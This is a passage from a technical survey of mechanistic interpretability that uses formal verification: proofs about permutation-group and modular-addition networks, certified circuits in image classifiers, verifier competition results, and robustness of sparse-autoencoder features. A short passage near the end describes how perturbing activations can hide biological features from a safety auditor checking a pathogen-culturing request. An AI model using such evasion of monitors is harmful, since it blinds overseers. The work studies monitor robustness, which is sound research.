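Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how they fit together. Their account starts from five evenly spaced vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_5$ in four dimensions, the corners of a four-dimensional version of a tetrahedron. The matrices of the standard representation permute these vectors just as the group permutes the five objects. If a representation $\rho$ permutes a set of vectors $\mathcal{B}$, Wu and colleagues call $\mathcal{B}$ a $\rho$-set.

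Each neuron uses an ordered pair $\mathbf{b}, \mathbf{b}'$ from the set. Up to scaling, its tables are

$$l(x) = \mathbf{b}^\top \rho(x)\,\mathbf{a}, \qquad r(y) = -\mathbf{a}^\top \rho(y)\,\mathbf{b}', \qquad u(z) = -\mathbf{b}^\top \rho(z)\,\mathbf{b}',$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is a vector that all the neurons in the circuit share. A complete circuit covers all 25 pairs, and together its neurons compute

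$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{\mathbf{b},\mathbf{b}' \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbf{b}^\top \rho(z)\,\mathbf{b}'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\mathbf{b}^\top\rho(x)\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{a}^\top\rho(y)\mathbf{b}'\big].$$

Multiplying by $\rho(x)$ or $\rho(y)$ only shuffles the vectors in $\mathcal{B}$, and the sum runs over all pairs, so we can relabel the pairs without changing the total. This gives

$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{\mathbf{b},\mathbf{b}' \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbf{b}^\top \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\,\mathbf{b}'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\mathbf{a}^\top(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{b}')\big].$$

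The three permutations now appear only in the combination $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z = xy$.

To see why the logit peaks there, write $g$ for $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$ and $a_i$ for the number $\mathbf{a}^\top \mathbf{b}_i$. If the vectors have the scale they get from removing the direction $(1,1,1,1,1)$, then $\mathbf{b}_i^\top \rho(g)\,\mathbf{b}_j$ is $\tfrac45$ when $g$ sends $j$ to $i$ and $-\tfrac15$ otherwise. The formula becomes

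$$f = \text{constant} - \sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_{g(j)} - a_j\big).$$

So each object has a number, and an answer loses points whenever $g$ moves an object to a place with a higher number. The identity moves nothing, so the right answer loses no points. If the five numbers are all different, any other permutation moves at least one object to a place with a higher number. With the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the constant is 4, so the right answer scores 4. The closest wrong answers, which swap two neighbouring numbers, score 3.

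The account also explains why some representations are more common than others. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional representation. The standard representation permutes a set of five vectors, so a complete circuit needs $5^2 = 25$ neurons. The smallest such set for the other representation has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) reaches essentially the same structure through a theoretical construction for longer products.

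### From the account to a bound

To test the account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a trained network and an interpretation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. As with Max-of-K, the bound is valid even if the interpretation is wrong. The interpretation assigns each neuron a representation, a pair of vectors and a vector $\mathbf{a}$.

The program first checks that the group permutes the listed vectors and that $\mathbf{a}$ is the same throughout each circuit. It then builds an idealized network $\tilde f$, whose tables follow the formulas exactly.

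Next it computes the margin $M$, the smallest amount by which the idealized network's correct logit exceeds any incorrect one. The idealized output depends only on $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$, so every input pair produces the same logits in a different order. Running the idealized network on one pair therefore gives the margin for all 14,400.

The third step is to bound the distance between the idealized network and the real one. For each pair, the program computes a number $L(x,y)$ such that

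$$L(x,y) \;\ge\; \max_z \big|\tilde f(z) - f(z)\big| + \tilde f(xy) - f(xy).$$

The first term of $L(x,y)$ limits how much higher a wrong logit can be in the real network, and the rest is how much lower the right logit is. So the real network's right answer leads every wrong answer by at least $M - L(x,y)$. If $M$ is 10, the right logit is 2 lower, and no logit is off by more than 5, then the real lead is at least $10 - (5 + 2) = 3$.

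Finally, the program counts the pairs for which $M > L(x,y)$. Their share of all pairs is the accuracy bound.

Computing the distance exactly would mean comparing 120 logits for every pair, which is as slow as running the network on everything. The program uses a shortcut. If the neurons' activations are $n_i$ and the idealized output tables are $\tilde u_i$, the error from the output tables satisfies

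$$\Big|\sum_i (u_i(z) - \tilde u_i(z))\,n_i\Big| \;\le\; \|u(z) - \tilde u(z)\|_2\,\|n\|_2.$$

The program needs to compute the first factor's largest value over all 120 answers only once, and the second factor doesn't depend on the answer. The program handles errors in the activations in a similar way. This shortcut doesn't account for cancellation between neurons, so it can overstate structureless error, but the computation grows with the square of the group's size instead of its cube.

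Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, with 128 neurons each. Their verification program took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. It certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The average certified bound was 50.4%, with about half the networks close to 100% and most of the rest at 0%. A similar program based on the coset account never gave a bound above zero.

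### A wrong interpretation or a loose proof

Brute-force evaluation gives the 100 networks an average accuracy of essentially 100%, so the networks with a proved bound of zero still perform the task well. Either the interpretation is wrong for those networks, or it is right and the proof's bound is too loose to show it.

For the $\rho$-set account, most of the failures seem to come from the interpretation. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of them depart from the account because the vector $\mathbf{a}$ differs between neurons of the same circuit, which makes the relabelling step fail, or because some of the pairs $\mathbf{b}, \mathbf{b}'$ are missing, or both. The other 55 networks have an average bound of 91.7%. The average over all 100 is 50.4%, which is 55% of 91.7%, so the 45 networks that depart from the account contribute almost nothing to it.

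The researchers looked for these departures after seeing which bounds had failed, so the match is a little less impressive. But there is some separate evidence that the networks are different. Those with a varying $\mathbf{a}$ tend to have higher loss and larger weights, and the program doesn't use either to sort them. Wu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck at a poor solution. These networks still multiply permutations correctly, but nobody has fully described how they do it.

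The zeros for the coset account are harder to interpret. Stander and colleagues describe when a neuron's input is zero, but not how large it should be otherwise, and they don't mention the biases. To get a proof, Wu and colleagues therefore had to make worst-case assumptions about everything the account leaves open. The resulting idealized networks had positive margins, but the bound on their distance from the real networks always exceeded those margins. Retraining without biases did not help. Wu and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an interpretation.

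A tight bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation, although, as with circuits, it does not show that no other explanation works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. But someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and the coset case shows that a clumsy translation can make a good explanation look bad.

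Here the algebra settles part of the dispute without any bound. Wu and colleagues prove that if a table is constant on cosets and built from a single irreducible representation, it must have the $\rho$-set form. The two earlier accounts are therefore compatible, and each is incomplete. The dispute has continued for other architectures. The LessWrong post *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested* compares the matrix and coset accounts on a one-layer transformer and finds no advantage for cosets, but does not fully settle the question.

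The $\rho$-set account works less well on other groups. It does not fit 48% of the networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects. Wu and colleagues also failed to get meaningful bounds on the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its answer.

### A ReLU layer as numerical integration

Networks that add whole numbers modulo some number, as on a clock face, are among the best-studied models in interpretability. Researchers had worked out the inputs and outputs of their MLP layer, but they established the connection between the two by running the layer on every input. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to explain how the layer computes its outputs. They used a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 59, with attention weights fixed in advance, so the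 512 ReLUs of its MLP are the only nonlinear part.

The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies. Most neurons use mainly one frequency $k$. Let $\omega = 2\pi k/59$. For inputs $m$ and $n$, a neuron with phase $\phi_i$ computes roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\tfrac{\omega}{2}(m+n) + \phi_i)]$, apart from a scale factor that all neurons of that frequency share. It multiplies this value by a weight close to $\cos(\omega c + 2\phi_i)$ and adds the result to the logit of each answer $c$. Yip and colleagues found that the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and that the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

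If there were infinitely many neurons, with every phase equally common, their total contribution would be an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{\omega}{2}(m+n) + \phi)\big]\cos(\omega c + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(\omega(m + n - c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. The formula follows from substituting $\theta = \phi + \tfrac{\omega}{2}(m+n)$. The range still covers one full turn, so the limits can stay the same. The second cosine becomes $\cos(2\theta - \omega(m+n-c))$. Expanding it gives a sine term, which integrates to zero by symmetry, and a cosine term, which integrates to $\cos(\omega(m+n-c))$ times $\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos\theta\cos 2\theta\,d\theta = \tfrac23$.

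A real layer has finitely many neurons, and Yip and colleagues interpret each one as a rectangle under this curve. Suppose there are eight neurons with phases $\pi/4$ apart, including one at zero, and that $m + n = c = 0$. The curve is then $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos\phi]\cos 2\phi$. Its height is 1 at $\phi = 0$ and 0 at the other seven phases, so the rectangles have total area $\pi/4 \approx 0.785$, while the integral is 0.667. With sixteen evenly spaced neurons, the total is 0.693. The error also depends on the input. If the sum of the inputs shifts the curve by half the gap between phases, the eight rectangles give 0.601.

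A proof has to cover every input without trying each one. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2 in size, whatever $m$, $n$ and $c$ are. Within a rectangle of width $w$ centred on its neuron's phase, the curve can therefore move away from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the centre, which gives an error of at most

$$2\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} |t|\,dt = \frac{w^2}{2}.$$

For $N$ evenly spaced neurons, $w = 2\pi/N$ and the total error is at most $2\pi^2/N$. With 16 neurons, this bound is 1.23, which is useless because it exceeds the integral, 0.667. With 128 neurons, the bound is 0.15. The trained network has four main frequencies and about 128 neurons for each, but they are not evenly spaced. For one frequency, the gaps between phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The calculation still works, with one term for each neuron, plus a term for neurons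 whose output phase is not exactly double the input phase.

The calculation doesn't mention the inputs, so one number covers all of them, and the cost grows linearly with the number of neurons. Yip and colleagues applied it to the absolute-value part of the ReLU, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12|t|$, because the linear part integrates to zero. As a fraction of the integral's average size, the results for the four frequencies are:

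| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound, in linear time | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are below 1, so they are better than assuming the layer contributes nothing, but they are 11 to 16 times larger than the actual error. Where phases are crowded together, the rectangles cover too much of the curve, and nearby gaps partly offset the excess. Yip and colleagues don't know how to account for this cancellation efficiently. Of the 151 networks they examined with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies for every neuron. The approximation was accurate for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

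This result partly answers the complaint that interpretability leaves nonlinear layers unexplained, because it explains a whole layer of ReLUs with a formula and bounds the error without running the network on the inputs. But the theorem covers only the main term of the layer's output and omits smaller contributions, including the biases and the path that bypasses the MLP. It therefore does not bound the error in the final logits or the network's accuracy.

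The shared scale factor, $|\cos(\tfrac{\omega}{2}(m-n))|$, is close to zero for some pairs of inputs, where a network that relied on the main term alone would barely separate right from wrong answers. A formula with this factor explains 86% of the variance in the real logits, while one without it explains 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one, which the bound on the main term leaves out. This second frequency adds to the right answer's logit where the main term is weak.

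Other researchers have since proved theorems about idealized versions of such networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) both show that a ReLU layer built from waves with random phases adds correctly in the limit of infinite width. These results support the integration picture, but they guarantee nothing about a particular trained network. Similarly, the correctness of the matrix algorithm for groups is a theorem, but the claim that trained networks use it is an empirical finding (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). Wu and colleagues' program connects the theory to individual trained networks by bounding each one's distance from the ideal network.

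*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) defines approximate cosets, which exist even when the modulus is prime. It uses them to unify several interpretations of modular addition and to connect these interpretations to the circuits found in permutation networks.

### Proofs without a hand-written argument

All of these proofs required people to study one kind of network closely and then write a program for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to scaling and outlines a general recipe, along the lines that Gross had described to Filan. Given any network and a crosscoder trained on all its layers, the proof compares the crosscoder's reconstruction with the real activations, one layer at a time. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error bound after layer $l$, then

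$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can stretch the distance between two inputs, and $\delta_l$ bounds the new error at that layer. The stretching compounds. If every $K_l$ were 3, an early error could grow 81-fold over four layers.

The new error is also large. To keep the calculation short, the proof treats each MLP neuron as if only its strongest feature were acting on it, and counts the rest as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total on average. The bounds are useful for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model, as Gross had expected. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also notes that hand-built proofs of accuracy and circuits certified by automatic verifiers are still limited to small models.

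## Certified circuits in image classifiers

An automatic verifier searches for proofs, so nobody has to write a separate argument for each kind of network. Hadad and colleagues used one, α,β-CROWN, to find circuits in four small vision networks. These circuits stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network either as the input varies over a region (input robustness) or as the patched values outside the circuit vary (patching robustness).

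### Joining the network and its circuit

A verifier takes a single network as input, but both definitions compare a circuit with the network that contains it. Hadad and colleagues therefore copy the network, restrict the copy to the circuit, and join it to the original to form one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding.

For input robustness, both halves read the same input, and in the copy zeros replace the activations outside the circuit. With ten classes, the joined network has twenty outputs. If $k$ is the correct class of the image, the specification is

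$$|y_k - y_{10+k}| \le \delta,$$

where $y_k$ comes from the full network and $y_{10+k}$ from the circuit. This is an ordinary linear condition on the outputs, so the verifier can check it like any other.

The shared input makes the bound much tighter. Suppose the full network's logit ranges from 5 to 9 over the region, and the circuit's logit is always exactly 0.5 lower. A verifier that bounded the two logits separately could only show that they differ by at most 4.5, the gap between the network's maximum of 9 and the circuit's minimum of 4.5. α,β-CROWN bounds each quantity by linear functions of the input, so variation that both logits share can cancel.

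For patching robustness, the circuit half receives the fixed image $x$, and the full half receives an image $z$ that varies over the region. Extra connections copy the activations outside the circuit from the full half into the circuit half, so the patches take exactly the combinations of values that images in the region can produce. The verifier compares the circuit's output with the network's known output on $x$. To certify both properties at once, the researchers join three copies.

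### Four standards for a small circuit

The whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself, so a certificate tells us little unless the circuit is small. The toy network from earlier shows that "as small as possible" has several meanings. Its six components compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0,$$

and a circuit counts as faithful if its components, combined with exclusive or, give $x_2$ as the whole network does.

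| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists inside it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | $v_1$ |

In the quasi-minimal example, $v_6$ is useless. The locally minimal example has no useless single component, but we can delete $v_2$ and $v_3$ together, because they cancel. Nothing can go from the pair $v_2, v_4$, although $v_1$ alone does the same job with one component. (Hadad and colleagues give $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their quasi-minimal example, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since every single deletion breaks it.)

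The main algorithm is greedy. It starts with the whole network and considers each component once, from the last layer back to the first. It deletes a component if the verifier proves that the circuit is still faithful without it, and otherwise keeps it. This takes one verifier query per component. A slower variant repeats the pass until nothing changes. This guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of queries may grow with the square of the network's size.

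On the toy network, the greedy algorithm deletes $v_6$ and then stops, because every further single deletion fails. Deleting $v_5$, for instance, leaves four components that give $x_1$ instead of $x_2$. The algorithm therefore returns five components, although one would be enough.

### When greedy deletion works

The algorithm gets stuck because adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. The circuit $v_1$ is faithful, but adding $v_2$ changes its output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$. A faithfulness criterion is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful.

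With a monotonic criterion, the greedy algorithm always returns a subset-minimal circuit. If the returned circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit, some component $c$ would be in the returned circuit but not in the smaller one. When the algorithm tested whether $c$ could be deleted, the other remaining components would have included the entire smaller circuit. By monotonicity, those components would have been faithful, so the algorithm would have deleted $c$.

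Hadad and colleagues prove that the criterion is monotonic, meaning that a certified circuit stays certified when components are added, under three conditions. First, the circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust simultaneously. Second, the region that supplies the patches must contain the region of inputs. Third, if one input gives some components certain values and another input gives other components certain values, a single input in the region must produce both sets of values. An added component computes its own value instead of receiving a patch, but under these conditions the earlier certificate already covers that value in combination with the remaining patches.

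The mixing condition is so strong that trained networks almost certainly fail it. Even the two-neuron absolute-value network fails it, because each neuron can output 1 for some $x$ between −1 and 1, but no $x$ makes both do so. In a layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so the two could mix freely only if the second layer's activations were constant over the region. Subset-minimality is therefore not proved for trained networks, though it is reasonable to hope for. The robustness certificates remain valid without it.

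### Searching for the smallest circuit

A subset-minimal circuit may still be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. To look for the smallest one, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. If the faithfulness criterion is monotonic, a verifier can recognise a blocking set by deleting its components from the full network and checking that the remaining circuit is not faithful.

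Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. The converse also holds, because the components outside an unfaithful circuit form a blocking set that shares no member with the circuit. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set, the smallest set that includes a member of each blocking set.

If the smallest blocking sets among four components $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{c, d\}$, the minimum hitting set is $\{a, c\}$. A greedy search that deleted $c$ first would have to keep the other three, so its result would be subset-minimal but have three components instead of two.

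Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often find one. Finding all the blocking sets is harder, so the researchers tested only groups of up to three components. A network with 34 neurons has 6,579 such groups. The tests are independent, and the researchers ran 14 in parallel. If the resulting circuit passes verification, it is the smallest possible. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, since covering only some of the blocking sets can't take more components than covering all of them.

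The experiment used 50 images of handwritten digits. Some greedy circuits matched the lower bound exactly, and no certified circuit fell below it. The bound assumes monotonicity, so this second result is mild evidence that the assumption does little harm in practice. The results exclude one case in which the criterion was so loose that an empty circuit passed.

### What the certificates cover

The main experiments use four networks. The CIFAR-10 network sorts small photographs into ten classes, the MNIST network reads handwritten digits, the GTSRB network recognises German traffic signs, and the TaxiNet network estimates a steering value from runway images. The components are 34 neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others, with 72 for CIFAR-10, 48 for GTSRB and 8 for TaxiNet. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image.

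Each circuit covers a region consisting of three test images and all images that differ from one of them by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ in every pixel. For comparison, the researchers ran the same greedy search with a sampling test, which allowed a deletion if the circuit's output stayed close to the network's on the three images. They then used the verifier to check the resulting circuits over the whole region.

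The sampled circuits held over the region in 46.5% of cases on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on GTSRB, 19.2% on MNIST and 9.5% on TaxiNet. The certified circuits are guaranteed to hold, and all of them did, because the algorithm deletes a component only after a proof. They were slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters against 16.5 on CIFAR-10, 15.8 neurons against 12.6 on MNIST, 29.6 filters against 28.9 on GTSRB, and 6.8 against 5.8 on TaxiNet. They also took much longer to find. A certified circuit on CIFAR-10 took about 2,970 seconds, roughly 13,000 times as long as the 0.23 seconds for a sampled one, and even on the eight-filter TaxiNet network the search took three minutes.

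The sampling test is a weak baseline because it never tried an altered image. Testing a few hundred altered images as well, or searching for ones that break the agreement, would probably do better with a fraction of the verifier's compute. The comparison does show that agreement on three images is little evidence of agreement on images very close to them.

The regions are also very small. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The regions extend about four of these steps in each direction for CIFAR-10 ($\epsilon = 0.015$) and two and a half for MNIST ($\epsilon = 0.01$). For GTSRB, $\epsilon$ is 0.001, a quarter of the smallest change such a file can record.

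Certified circuits were larger for larger regions. On MNIST, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 increased the average to 7.9 of 8 filters, and a circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains almost nothing about it. The growth may partly reflect timeouts, because each query had a 45-second limit and the algorithm keeps any component it can't prove is safe to remove.

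What a certificate guarantees also depends on the output condition. The main experiments bound only the correct class's logit, so a circuit can pass even if another class's logit becomes higher. When Hadad and colleagues required every logit on MNIST to stay within 4 of its original value, the certified circuits averaged 28.1 neurons.

The tests of patching robustness compared certified circuits with circuits found by patching in zeros or mean values. Depending on the network, the zero-patched circuits were robust in 38% to 58% of cases and the mean-patched ones in 33% to 63%. These figures exclude undecided cases, which made up 31% of cases on CIFAR-10. The certified circuits were about the same size as the others, and smaller on MNIST (17.0 neurons against 20.0 and 19.2).

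The smaller size is less surprising given that patches from images very close to the original barely differ from the activations they replace. If the region shrank to the original image alone, every patch would restore the original value, and even an empty circuit would pass. A patching certificate over a small region therefore shows only that the components outside the circuit need not respond to small changes in the image, though the network may still need them.

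These certificates do not establish what a component represents. For example, the certified circuit for some bird photographs has a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacks. On an altered bird image, this filter was the only one of the four in that layer to respond strongly and positively to the area below the bird, where much of the alteration was. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the filter may help to stabilise the signal there. This is a guess based on one image, and the certificate would still be valid if the guess were wrong.

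### Stability when the examples change

A circuit certified on three photographs of birds may differ from one certified on three others. *Certified Circuits* addresses this by certifying the search for a circuit instead of the circuit's behaviour. The method works with any search algorithm that takes a set of examples and returns a list of components.

The method deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the certified circuit if the search selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, and certifies a component as outside the circuit if the search leaves it out in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs. The method abstains on the remaining components and also leaves them out of the circuit. In the vision experiments, $p$ is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.95.

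The guarantee concerns datasets that differ from the original by at most $r$ edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes every edited example, and the search then sees the same data in both cases. The probability that it selects a given component can therefore change by at most $1 - p^r$. If that probability was above $\tau$, it remains above one half as long as

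$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

With the default settings the right-hand side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit.

*Certified Circuits* states a theorem that a certified component keeps its status after any edit to the examples within the given radius. This is slightly too strong, because such an edit can change "in" or "out" to "undecided", though it can't change one to the other. Suppose a search always selects a neuron unless one odd photograph is among the examples. Random deletion removes that photograph 60% of the time, so adding it lowers the neuron's selection rate from 100% to 60%. The majority still favours the neuron, but the rate is now below the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain.

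The experiments include radii of up to 59 edits. The formula requires $p$ to be at least 0.988 for a radius of 59, so each run uses about 1% of the examples, which is practical only with a large dataset.

This guarantee is statistical. The selection rates are estimated from 1,000 random runs, and an unlucky set of runs could produce a false certificate, with a probability of at most 0.1%. A verifier's proof over a region involves no sampling, so it has no such error rate. The certificate also covers something different, namely whether the search returns the same neurons when its examples are edited. A search that ignored its examples and always returned the same hundred neurons would pass for any number of edits, even if those neurons did nothing useful.

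Experiments are therefore needed to show whether stable circuits are better. In ResNet-101, an image classifier far larger than the four networks above, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while the ordinary circuits reached 83% accuracy with 70% of them. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94%, the ordinary circuits 60% and the full network 7%.

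A circuit that is 87 percentage points more accurate than its own network can't be a faithful account of what the network does with those images. The score is so high partly because the researchers tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A "crocodile" circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The results don't show whether the circuits isolate the evidence for a class or are just biased towards it.

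The size reductions in GPT-2 are easier to interpret, because accuracy was 100% with and without certification. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the certified circuit used 13% of the connections between components, compared with 30% for the uncertified circuit. On a task of comparing numbers, it used 1% compared with 4%. Some pictures also suggest that the method removes incidental cues. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons on which the method abstains respond to hands and wrists.

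The repeated runs can share most of their computation, so certification takes only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search. The method does not need bounds on the network's internal activations, so it works on networks for which no verifier could compute them.

### How far verifiers reach

The verifier limits the size of network in which a circuit's behaviour can be certified. The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best public measure of progress in verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related cases, each with a network, a specification and a time limit. The limits for one benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours, so most cases get between 20 seconds and a few minutes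 on a single machine.

In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. These are its results on some of the benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

| Networks | Parameters | What the specification covers | Time per case | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft controllers | 13,000 | Ranges of five inputs | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
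| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | A whole bounded state space with 2 to 6 dimensions | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | All values from 0 to 1 for up to 100 inputs | about 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
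| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The verifier handled all the networks built from 3-SAT formulas. These resemble the networks in the hardness proofs, so even networks of that form are not always hard to verify at this size. The safety certificates come closest to a global property, because the specification covers every state the system can be in, but the networks involved have at most six inputs. The specifications for the large image classifiers are all local.

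The vision transformers have the worst results in the table, though they have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation to make verification easier. One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases, but the benchmark contains almost no false specifications, so it can't show whether a tool wrongly reports proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

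Verifier errors matter for circuits because a certificate depends on the verifier being free of bugs. The 2026 scoring recorded one faulty answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108 cases.

The contest also introduced a new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, which can describe properties of several networks at once. The older format couldn't, which is one reason for joining a network and its circuit by hand. With the new format, comparing a circuit with its network could become a standard kind of query. Four benchmarks exist only in this format, and α,β-CROWN settled all 200 of their cases.

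The difficulty of each query is a bigger obstacle to certifying circuits in larger models than the number of queries. The CIFAR-10 search took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, a greedy pass over all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2's MLP sublayers would take about 17 days, or less on several machines. But each query would involve two joined copies of a 12-block transformer, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 cases unsettled even for single transformers with two or three layers.

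## Certified bounds on sparse features in language models

Verifiers can't yet handle all of GPT-2 in a single query, so Ladner and Althoff work one layer at a time, proving an upper bound on how much a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can differ from the part of the model it replaces. On a laptop, the proofs took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer. As far as Ladner and Althoff know, these are the first formal guarantees for the interpretation of a large language model.

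### Changing the words of a sentence

Before proving anything, the researchers measured how easily the features change. Each test used a Wikipedia sentence and one target word in it, chosen for its many meanings. They reworded only the text before the target, because these models read from left to right and later words can't affect the target's activations. The mildest change swapped one content word for a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. A stronger one swapped every content word before the target, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence.

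They then measure the overlap between the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the change by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. This index falls quickly. Replacing five of the 20 features lowers it from 1 to 15/25, or 0.6.

The table gives the index for the worst layer of each model.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
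|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
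| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An index of 0.27 means eight or nine of the 20 features stay on the list, and 0.05 means about two do. GPT-2's autoencoder is the least stable of the nine networks, while its transcoder keeps about 16 features after one synonym. In both Gemma models the autoencoder is more stable than the transcoder, so transcoders aren't more stable in general. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had already reported that small changes to the input could alter autoencoder features in several open models.

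These figures probably overstate how much a real synonym changes the features. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff run the paraphrases through the model, record the target word's activation vector each time, and take the smallest box that contains all the vectors. They then search the box for the vector that changes the top 20 features most, but there may be no sentence that produces this vector.

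The same caveat applies to their example of the safety auditor who misses a request about culturing a pathogen. The test sentence is a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment, and replacing "someone" with "somebody" is a permitted change. In Gemma 2, four of the eight strongest features at "culture" had biological labels, such as mold growth and cell biology. The researchers searched the box for a vector that would suppress those four, and found one at which all four left the top eight. This shows that small changes to the activations can hide the biological reading, but not that writing "somebody" does.

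### Bounding the difference

The proofs use the same boxes. The aim is to establish $\delta$-equivalence, which means that for every vector in the box, no coordinate of the replacement network's output is off by more than $\delta$. Ladner and Althoff turn this into an ordinary verification problem by building a difference network, which feeds the same vector to the MLP and the transcoder and subtracts one output from the other. For an autoencoder, the difference network subtracts the reconstruction from the input vector.

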